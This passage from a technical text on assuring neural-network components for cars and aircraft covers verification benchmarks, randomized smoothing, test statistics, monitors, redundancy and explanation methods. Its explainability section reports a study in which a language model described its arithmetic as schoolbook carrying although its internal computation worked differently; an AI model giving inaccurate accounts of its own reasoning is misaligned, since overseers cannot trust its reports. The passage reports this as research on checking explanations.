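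One benchmark covers object detection with a simplified version of the YOLO detector. The best tool proved 66 of its 72 properties. Each property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object after the input changes. Extra boxes do not violate it, so a team that needs to limit false detections of stop signs would have to write a second property.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A developer who uses a verifier's output in a safety case also needs evidence that the verifier is reliable. Some benchmarks help because their designers created problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to output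 its proof so that a simpler program could check it.

Many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one computer and not on another. The error budget for converting a network to the on-board computer can help account for rounding. If a verifier proves that the score stays above 0.05, and the on-board score never differs from the exact one by more than 0.01, the decision is the same on board. Without such a margin, the proof applies only to the network as computed with exact arithmetic.

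### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to analyse the network's internal structure, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. The developer builds a new classifier g around the network f. To classify an input, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies that receive each answer also changes only slightly.

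Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how far the input can move in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and no other answer has a probability above p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every input within the distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with 99% probability. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

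Nobody knows p_A exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this gives a radius of 0.58. The guarantee is probabilistic because the sample could make p_A look higher than it is. On average, up to ten of every 10,000 images certified this way could have false certificates.

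Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, a radius of 0.58 allows each to change by only 0.0015, which is less than half of one step on the 255-step scale. More noise would give a larger radius but would make f less accurate, because f would have to recognise signs in noisier images.

The guarantee also applies to g, not f, so the vehicle has to run g. It must therefore evaluate the network on many noisy copies of every frame and still leave enough time to brake. Because the noise is random, g can occasionally give different answers for the same frame, which a frozen network normally would not.

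### Testing with corrupted and simulated images

Most evidence about robustness to weather comes from tests on altered images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established this approach in 2019 with ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost, motion blur and sensor noise, to a standard collection of photographs at five levels of severity. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from about 76% on the original photographs to an average of about 39% on the corrupted ones.

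These corruptions are image filters that do not account for distance. ImageNet-C's fog, for example, lays the same kind of misty texture over near and distant objects. A simulator has the distance to every point, so it can apply the fog formula properly. It can also repeat one approach to a junction with only the position of the sun changed. Simulated tests can find serious weaknesses, such as the runway network's poor performance at night, but their results may not hold in the real world. Before relying on them, a team could recreate some real foggy drives in the simulator and check whether the network makes the same mistakes in the real and simulated versions.

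Data from another place can test a network without artificial changes to the inputs. Ladner and colleagues give results for a network trained on German traffic signs. It was right on 96.5% of German test images, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had kept only the sign types that the countries share. For a car that will only drive in Germany, this tests behaviour outside the ODD, which the ISO/IEC draft treats separately from robustness within the intended domain.

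Testers check robustness to deliberate attacks by running one themselves, usually a search that repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to cause a wrong answer. This can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves very little. The 2026 competition included 60 artificial problems, some with counterexamples that the designers had hidden from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, the tool PyRAT found seven, and SuperSimple, which uses a standard attack, found none.

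### What ISO/IEC 24029 requires

The published part 2 has few firm requirements on these points. Clearly defined attributes must determine the domain, and anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs must state a stability property.

The draft of part 3 covers statistical testing and is more detailed. (ISO/IEC closed the voting on it in April 2026, and it is not yet a standard.) Its main demands are:

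- Document the robustness objectives and the measures for them at the start of the project.
- Set thresholds before the assessment and justify them.
- Cover as much of the domain as possible, and check each part against its own threshold.
- Test each kind of change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.
- Collect new data regularly during operation and test it against the same thresholds.

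It also recommends checking the thresholds again after any change of hardware or arithmetic.

The ISO/IEC standard leaves the thresholds to the developer, which is probably unavoidable because it covers applications from speech recognition to cars. But one of its pass rules is based only on how far performance drops. Like Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement, that rule also needs an absolute limit on errors.

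According to the draft, some published robustness scores are also suitable only for comparing networks with each other. One such score estimates the smallest input change that would alter a decision, and another measures the curvature of the surface formed by the network's outputs. Neither should be used in a safety case as evidence that a single network is robust enough.

### From robustness to safety

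A network that answers "no sign" to every image is locally robust everywhere, at any ε, and it would drive through every junction. Researchers avoid this trap by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network is right and a verifier has proved that it stays right within ε. Ladner and colleagues list these figures for networks trained to be easy to verify:

| Images | ε | Right on the original images | Right and proved robust |
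|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255 misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. That would be a terrible trade for a stop-sign detector, which would miss signs on clear days to resist pixel changes that may never occur. Training for robustness makes sense only up to the range that the hazard analysis calls for.

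Proofs around sampled points also leave gaps between the proven regions. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a verifier can cover the whole space, since dividing each input's range into ten gives 100,000 boxes to check. Dividing the range of each of the 150,528 numbers in an image into ten gives 10 to the power of 150,528 boxes. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, but nobody can specify which part. Even the next frame from the same camera normally falls outside the proven region around the last one, because the brightness changes by far more than two steps wherever the edge of the sign has moved by a pixel.

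Pixel distance can be large for ordinary fog and small when a person is removed from the picture. In the fog example, a dark part of the sign with a brightness of 0.1 rises to 0.59 at 80 metres if the brightness of the fog is 0.8. That is about 125 steps out of 255, more than 60 times the change that ε = 2/255 allows, although such fog is ordinary weather within the ODD. If a person in a dark coat at night differs from the background by only two steps, the same picture without the person is within ε of the original. A network that is robust around the original must give the same answer to both pictures, so it is wrong about one of them.

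Researchers have responded by replacing pixel distance with semantic perturbations, which are changes described in physical terms. The team could put the fog formula in front of the network and treat the visibility V as the input. The verifier then has to cover a single variable, from 200 metres to clear air, and each value corresponds to a possible kind of fog. The proof still starts from particular photographs, but it covers each one across that range of visibility.

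One example of this approach from the competition is the MetaRoom benchmark, where the changes are movements of a camera indoors. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and a camera on a moving car will shake much more. The benchmark also gives every pixel its own range, which discards information about how the pixels change together, just as the interval method discarded the fact that h₁ and h₂ shared an input.

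When no formula describes a change, developers can train a second network to generate the images. One benchmark joins an image generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft. The combined system has only four inputs for the verifier to consider: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a wet taxiway if it never generates one. Because the generator is also a learned component, the team would need separate evidence that its images are realistic and varied enough.

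Global properties leave no gaps. A 2026 benchmark on safety certificates for control systems requires proofs over the entire range of states, and three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the systems had two to six state variables. Such proofs are the strongest robustness evidence available. They are not yet feasible for camera images, but a developer whose component takes speeds, heights and temperatures as inputs should try for them first.

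Developers of camera systems can weight robustness results by how often each kind of input occurs, as they would weight results from a balanced test set. Suppose clear weather makes up 90% of driving, and changes within the stated range cause errors in 0.1% of cases there. Fog makes up 8% of driving, with errors in 2% of cases, and low sun makes up 2%, with errors in 10% of cases. The weighted error rate is 0.45%. Low sun is the rarest condition but contributes the most to that rate, so the team knows to collect more low-sun data.

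Zhao and colleagues use the same idea when they add up the regions of input space that a tool has proved stable. The ISO/IEC draft includes related methods that estimate the probability of a violation and compare it with a preset limit. Turning such an estimate into a defensible failure rate takes further statistics, and the weights have to come from records of real driving. The weights do not help against an attacker, who can choose the rare input on purpose.

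## Bounding the failures that remain

A proof of local robustness covers a small region around one input, and a coverage count shows which conditions the team has tested. A system safety assessment also requires an estimate of how often the component will fail in service. Developers can use tests to set an upper bound on that rate, and the rest of the system must handle the failures that the bound still allows.

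### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of encounters. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance 5% or less. The number of tests it needs is therefore the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p

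The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. Showing that a flight control function fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need 82 years to log them.

Any failure during the tests raises the number:

| Failures seen | Tests needed | For a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
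|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63,000 |

The team has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good enough, its real confidence is lower than 95%.

A component that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this kind of test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. So the team needs a component with a failure rate well below the limit, or enough tests to allow for a few failures.

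### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that tests are independent, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames take less than 17 minutes to record, perhaps on one street in one kind of weather. If each pedestrian stays in view for two seconds, those frames contain about 500 encounters, and 500 encounters without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 167. Even this may be too optimistic, because encounters on the same drive share the same light and dirt on the lens, so a cautious team would count drives instead.

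Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands hardly matters when failures are rare or absent, but they call for more studies of this dependence. The belief is plausible for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, where months may pass between demands, but not for a system that processes frames 33 milliseconds apart.

The test conditions must also resemble those in service. Suppose fog makes up 2% of encounters and the team tests only in clear weather. A network that misses everyone in fog could pass all 30,000 tests, yet its true failure rate would be at least 1 in 50, which is 200 times the limit.

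Finally, the component must stay the same, so retraining resets the count to zero. A team that releases a new version every month may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

Evidence from development can make up for some of the missing tests. In the conservative Bayesian method that Zhao and colleagues use, if an assessor starts out 90% confident that a system never fails, and the system then handles n demands without a failure, the chance that it also handles the next n is at least 97%. That chance is at least 83% if the assessor starts out 50% confident, and the method gives no guarantee without some initial confidence that the system never fails.

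An assessor might reach 90% confidence in a short conventional program with a formal proof. Zhao and colleagues describe the careful processes of aviation software as a means of building confidence in "possible perfection". Some error is unavoidable in a neural network that processes camera images, because people sometimes disagree about the right label for an image. Its assessor therefore has to start from a failure rate above zero, which weakens the result.

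### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. One of the simplest has this form:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training examples, N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and the statement holds with confidence 1 − δ. N matters because a procedure with more networks to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

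A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With 100,000 training images, the square root is about 10.5, so the theorem guarantees an error rate below 1,050%. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous because it is true but excludes nothing. The bound is much tighter for a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights and 100 million independent examples, where the square root is only 0.04.

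In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a tighter bound on error, about 16%, for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The network's measured error was about 3%.

An ordinary test set usually gives a tighter bound. If the team freezes the network before looking at the test data, N is 1 because there is only one network to consider. With 30,000 independent tests, the square root is then 0.007. Generalisation bounds are attractive because developers can calculate some of them before training, while they are still choosing an architecture and deciding how much data to use.

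EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out, among other things, whether such bounds are of practical use. Its results are in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), and Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarise them. The project had three aviation use cases:

- Transcribing radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots, with a target of at most 10 word errors per 100 words
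- Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- Reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu with a neural network

For the speech models, the bounds were vacuous both before and after training, because the models have so many parameters. One of the public models has over 314 million. The word error rates show what the bounds failed to warn about:

| Model | Airbus recordings from French airports | Recordings from other sources |
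|---|---|---|
| Airbus's own model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| A public model, as downloaded | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| The same public model after training on Airbus recordings | 14.76% | 29.85% |

Airbus's model nearly met its target at home and got almost everything wrong elsewhere. It had learned from English spoken with a French accent, and it did not know the names of foreign airports and airlines. A tighter bound would not have predicted this, because these theorems assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. (The bounds were still correct on the test data, which shows how little a correct bound can mean.)

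Galibert and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as networks generalise better. The MLEAP Consortium could not get an acceptable guarantee on a small trial problem, classifying pictures of clothing, and relied instead on what it calls "a bundle of clues".

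One alternative it explored is conformal prediction, in which the network returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer uses separate data to adjust the size of the sets so that they contain the right answer, say, 95% of the time. This works for networks of any size, but the 95% is an average over all inputs, so the remaining 5% could all be cases of people at night.

### Evidence from the road

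Operation provides far more data than any test campaign. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
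| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figure for injuries includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the allowance, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Outside researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each crash's description whether a person would have reported it. Only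 Waymo had published the mileage needed for such a comparison.

This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on these streets, but it fits the assumptions of the test calculation less well. Waymo pools all its software releases, so the figures describe a series of different systems. It argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that safety researchers commonly group versions this way. Before deploying a new release, Waymo completes a safety case to show that it is safe enough, and it uses the crash data only as a check afterwards.

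Waymo acknowledges that even 271 million miles are too few for a separate conclusion about deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to deaths. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers.

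The figures also cover only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways for a comparison. In early November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to bypass a traffic break, in which the highway patrol slows or stops traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too.

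A car can have a low crash rate on city streets and still pose a serious hazard on freeways, because the operating conditions differ. Crash counts also omit hazardous events that don't end in a crash, such as a car driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone. A safety case that relies on operational data should therefore count hazardous events as well as crashes, and report both separately for each part of the ODD.

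### From the whole car to one component

A crash rate measures the complete system, which in Waymo's case includes several kinds of sensor, the driving software and remote staff whom the car can ask for help. It therefore reveals little about any one component. If a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the rest of the system catches all but one in 1,000 of those misses, the system as a whole fails to detect one pedestrian in a million. The rate would be the same if the network missed one in 10,000 and the rest of the system caught all but one in 100 of those misses.

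The difference matters when somebody changes the system. If a manufacturer puts either network into a cheaper car that has only a camera, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000 with one network and 1 in 10,000 with the other. The manufacturer could not have predicted which rate to expect from the original car's crash data.

The system's record limits only how often the component fails and the rest of the car does not compensate. To learn how often the component fails overall, the team needs to record its outputs and later compare them with a better reference. For example, engineers could check each camera detection against the laser scanner and the next few seconds of video. A fleet can supply many thousands of independent encounters from real traffic for this comparison, and failures count even if they had no consequences.

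### Monitors

Tests can support a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 for a camera network, and perhaps a somewhat lower one. The most demanding functions need a limit thousands of times lower, so the system's architecture has to provide the remaining reduction.

A run-time monitor is a separate function that checks the component's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response. One common type looks for inputs outside the ODD or unlike the training data. It gives each image a score, such as the distance between the network's internal outputs for that image and those for the training images, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, call a check of this kind an essential prerequisite for any performance guarantee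 on new data. The reason is that test results apply only to inputs like the ones in the test. (Some teams also use unusual explanations of the network's output as an alarm.)

The threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. In 2018 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant trained a network on small photographs in ten categories and showed it photographs from a different collection. They set each monitor to give false alarms on 5% of the normal images. A simple monitor that used the network's own confidence missed 34.7% of the images from the other collection, while their improved version missed 4.3%.

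These are favourable conditions. The inventors could tune the method on some foreign images, but a road team cannot tune for surprises it has not imagined. Later researchers have found that detection gets much harder when the foreign images resemble the training data.

Even the better result would be unusable on individual frames. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm about every 0.7 seconds. If one image in 1,000 is foreign, about 98% of the alarms are false. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the response, and a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next frame.

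False alarms can do harm too. Suppose a monitor makes a car brake hard for no reason in 5% of encounters, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind. That adds one collision per 20,000 encounters, which could easily outweigh the monitor's benefit. So the safety case has to show that the response is safe as well as the detection.

An input monitor also cannot catch a wrong answer to a familiar-looking image. For that, the system needs other safeguards.

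### Limits and back-ups

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the output. If a helicopter weighs three tonnes empty and its maximum permitted take-off weight is five tonnes, a few lines of conventional code can reject any estimate of take-off weight outside that range. Developers can assure this code by the usual methods, to the highest level if necessary. But an estimate within the range could still be wrong by up to two tonnes, or 40% of the maximum weight.

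A back-up function takes over when a monitor detects a problem or a limit is exceeded. Zhao and colleagues describe the "simplex" architecture, in which a main classifier passes control to a simpler one whenever its confidence is low. Developers make the back-up simple enough to verify formally, even if it performs less well. In a car, this could be conventional software that uses radar to brake for any large object ahead. It would not recognise a pedestrian as such and might react late, but engineers can specify its behaviour exactly.

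The back-up helps only if the switch to it works. A network that is confidently wrong never hands over control. Some designs therefore let the back-up act at any time, so that the car brakes if either channel finds an obstacle. This removes the dependence on the network's confidence, but the car now reacts to the false alarms of both channels. (The braking system that Uber disabled in the Tempe car could have played this part.)

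Cima and colleagues include the division of assurance levels between the network and the other components in the safety assessment. A designer would like to rely mostly on a conventional back-up so that the network needs less assurance. The size of that reduction depends on how often the network and the back-up fail together.

### When failures coincide

Take a detector that fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and a monitor that misses 5% of failures. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected failure is

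0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Now suppose that low sun shines into the camera in 1% of encounters and makes both functions worse. These invented figures give the same averages:

| | Ordinary encounters (99%) | Low sun (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Monitor would miss a failure | 4.4% | 60% | 5% |
| Detector fails and monitor misses it | 0.0004% | 5.4% | 0.054% |

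The real risk is about 1 in 1,800, eleven times the first estimate. The monitor misses more than half of the detector's failures because most of them happen in low sun. A team that tested the monitor by inserting artificial failures into randomly chosen encounters would still measure a 5% miss rate. The correlation between the two kinds of failure is 0.07, which many people would consider negligible.

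Without evidence about the correlation, the only safe assumption is that the monitor misses every failure of the detector. The risk is then 1 in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

Redundant networks have the same problem. Two detectors that each fail in 1 encounter in 1,000 would fail together once in a million encounters if they were independent. If both behave like the detector in the table, they fail together about once in 12,000, almost always in low sun. Zhao and colleagues point out that a "hard" demand is likely to make both channels fail. They consider it an open problem to derive each channel's reliability requirement from the pair's.

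Conventional software has this weakness as well. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Across a million tests, the versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks may well be worse, since developers often train them on the same public images or start from the same pre-trained model. Copies of one network offer no diversity, so when three Waymo cars drive into the same closure, the second and third failures are not independent of the first.

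Different training data and architectures help a little, but a different kind of sensor helps more. With a radar that fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 regardless of the light, the rate at which camera and radar both fail, across low-sun and ordinary encounters combined, would return to one in a million. The designers would then have to look for conditions that affect both sensors, such as very heavy rain, and for shared parts, such as the power supply, the clock and the software that combines the results.

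The team can measure the dependence directly by checking the monitor against real failures of the detector. Under the zero-failure rule, the team needs about 60 independent failures, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of them. A detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters takes about 60,000 encounters to produce that many. Engineers could collect failures faster by testing in bad conditions, but they would then have to weight the results by how common each condition is.

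Measurement cannot show that a system meets the limit for flight controls. If their failures are independent, a network that fails once in 10,000 hours and a back-up that fails once in 100,000 hours meet the target of one joint failure in a billion hours. But if 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the back-up, both fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate. Testing would again take three billion hours to show that such shared causes are rare enough. The argument for independence therefore has to rest on the design and on an analysis of every sensor, data source and assumption that the two channels share.

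## Using explanations as evidence

Tests can show that a car's detector and its back-up both fail in low sun, but not why. If glare hides people from the cameras, the car needs another kind of sensor. If both networks have learned to mistake long shadows for road markings, they need different training data. An explanation of the networks' outputs might help the team find out which.

What counts as a useful explanation depends on who needs it and on the claim it has to support:

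| Person | Question | Claim in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the network miss these people? | The team has found and removed the causes of known failures. |
| Assessor | Did the network pass its tests for the right reasons? | The test results will carry over to the road. |
| Operator | Should I act on this output? | The operator will catch most of the system's mistakes. |
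| Investigator | What happened before the accident? | The manufacturer can find the cause and prevent a repeat. |

Vidot and colleagues name the same four audiences for aviation. The purpose of an explanation also varies between projects. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one where no accident is permissible, so predicting the model's behaviour matters more.

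### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want a detailed view of the model. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

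For explanations used during development, the applicant identifies who needs them, what those people need, and which methods will provide them. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs relate to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour.

EASA also includes some functions here that most researchers would not call explanations. The system should give a level of confidence with its outputs, monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, and provide data for recording. The recording is probably the most valuable of these to an investigator. Engineers can rerun a frozen network and apply any explanation method afterwards, but only if the input image was recorded.

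How much explanation a user needs during operation depends on who makes the decisions. According to EASA, a system that highlights nearby traffic on a cockpit display needs no explanation beyond what the existing rules for displays require. An assistant that recommends a diversion has to explain enough for the pilot to judge the advice. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so it needs no operational explanation. Emergency braking in a car is close to this case, because the driver has no time to study a heat map in the half-second before a collision.

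The timing of an explanation also matters. EASA wants the crew to know before an AI system lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. More detail may improve understanding, but it also takes attention the crew may not have to spare.

EASA suggests ways to comply with its objectives on the clarity, relevance, detail and timing of explanations. Another objective is that explanations be valid, but EASA suggests no way to show that they are. This objective may be the hardest to meet, since a clear and timely explanation can still be false.

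### How the main methods work

Some models, such as small decision trees and short weighted sums, need no separate explanation. A reviewer can read them directly to check that they meet the requirements and do nothing else.

Other models need post hoc methods, which developers apply after training. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, tried several of these on a neural network that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The network uses 25 inputs, including heart rate, oxygen levels and depth of sedation.

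Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The tiny stop-sign network from the robustness calculations shows how much these shares depend on the attribution method. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the network's score is 0.3, and near that input the score equals 0.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ + 0.3.

| Method | Reference input | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0.5 | −1.5 |
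| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients add up these rates along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. Software calculates Shapley values by switching the inputs from their reference values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the changes in the score for each input.

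All these numbers are correct, but each is measured against a different reference. If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, then x₂ counts against a stop sign when the reference is black and in favour of one when the reference is grey, because its value of 0.2 is brighter than black and darker than grey. A safety case that uses attribution must therefore state and justify its reference. Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of each input in their data as the reference, which describes a patient with the lowest recorded heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen all at once.

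Jia and colleagues' attribution ranked sedation first and gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age. This matched clinicians' expectations, and they use the match as evidence that the network relies on valid clinical factors. The match is reassuring, but reviewers might also accept a false explanation if it agreed with their expectations.

Attribution on an image produces a heat map, which could support the claim that a detector responds to the stop sign and ignores the pole. The heat map would not show whether the detector used the sign's colour, shape or lettering.

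A counterfactual is an input that has been changed, ideally as little as possible, to give a different output. In the tiny network, raising x₂ from 0.2 to just above 0.4 means the stop sign is no longer detected. In a safety case, a counterfactual can prove that a particular fault exists, for example that a detector stops detecting a pedestrian when only the colour of their coat changes.

Jia and colleagues also use counterfactuals as evidence of robustness. For one patient, the software had to change at least five of the 25 inputs before the network's recommendation switched from continuing ventilation to stopping it. But this kind of search, like an adversarial attack, can miss a smaller change that would also switch the recommendation, so it cannot replace a proof. They accept that one patient is not enough and leave this part of their argument open.

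Concept-based methods test whether a network relies on a chosen concept. To test whether a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of zebra crossings, developers collect images with and without the stripes and find the direction in the network's internal outputs that best separates the two sets. They then measure how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "pedestrian". A low figure would support the claim that the detector does not depend on stripes. The method can only test concepts that somebody thought of, and the direction may represent something else that the striped images share, such as city streets.

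Some researchers try to work out a network's internal calculation. They break its activations into features that each respond to something recognisable, trace how the features affect one another, and switch some off to confirm the result. This could show how the network arrives at a dangerous output, but the researchers would need a complete account of the network to show that it has no other way of producing one.

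### Checking an explanation against the network

A system's explanation of its reasoning can be far from its real calculation. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another determined that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. A developer should therefore not use a system's own account of its reasoning as evidence unless other tests support it. The tracing method is also limited, since it gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

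Heat maps can be just as misleading. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple check that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redraws the map. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights whole regions, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed much the same and still outlined the object neatly. They mostly traced edges in the photograph, so they would have looked convincing even for a network that had learned nothing.

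Passing this check rules out only one way for an explanation to be wrong. Jia and colleagues mention a later evaluation, using different measures, in which Grad-CAM again did well but plain gradients did not stand out. They conclude that the field still lacks agreed measures for comparing methods.

Another check is to blank out the pixels the map ranks highest and see whether the score falls more than it does when random pixels are blanked out. If it doesn't, the map probably ranks the wrong pixels highest. But a photograph with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the blanking itself may cause part of any fall.

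### Shortcuts that explanations have found

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for the wrong reason. In the best-known demonstration, from 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course.

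| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations showed the parts of each photograph that most influenced the answer, which were mostly patches of snow. The explanations clearly helped, although the flaw was easy to see and nearly half the students had already suspected it.

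Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a shortcut that nobody had planted. An image classifier recognised horses well, but heat maps highlighted a line of text in the corner of some photographs, a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. This suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers proved it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the answer changed to "horse".

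The method works less well when people don't know what to look for. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on known shortcuts and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal the shortcuts to someone who didn't already know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also suggested a shortcut in networks that did not use one. Heat maps that show no sign of a shortcut are therefore weak evidence that a network has none. If they do suggest one, the team has a specific hypothesis to test.

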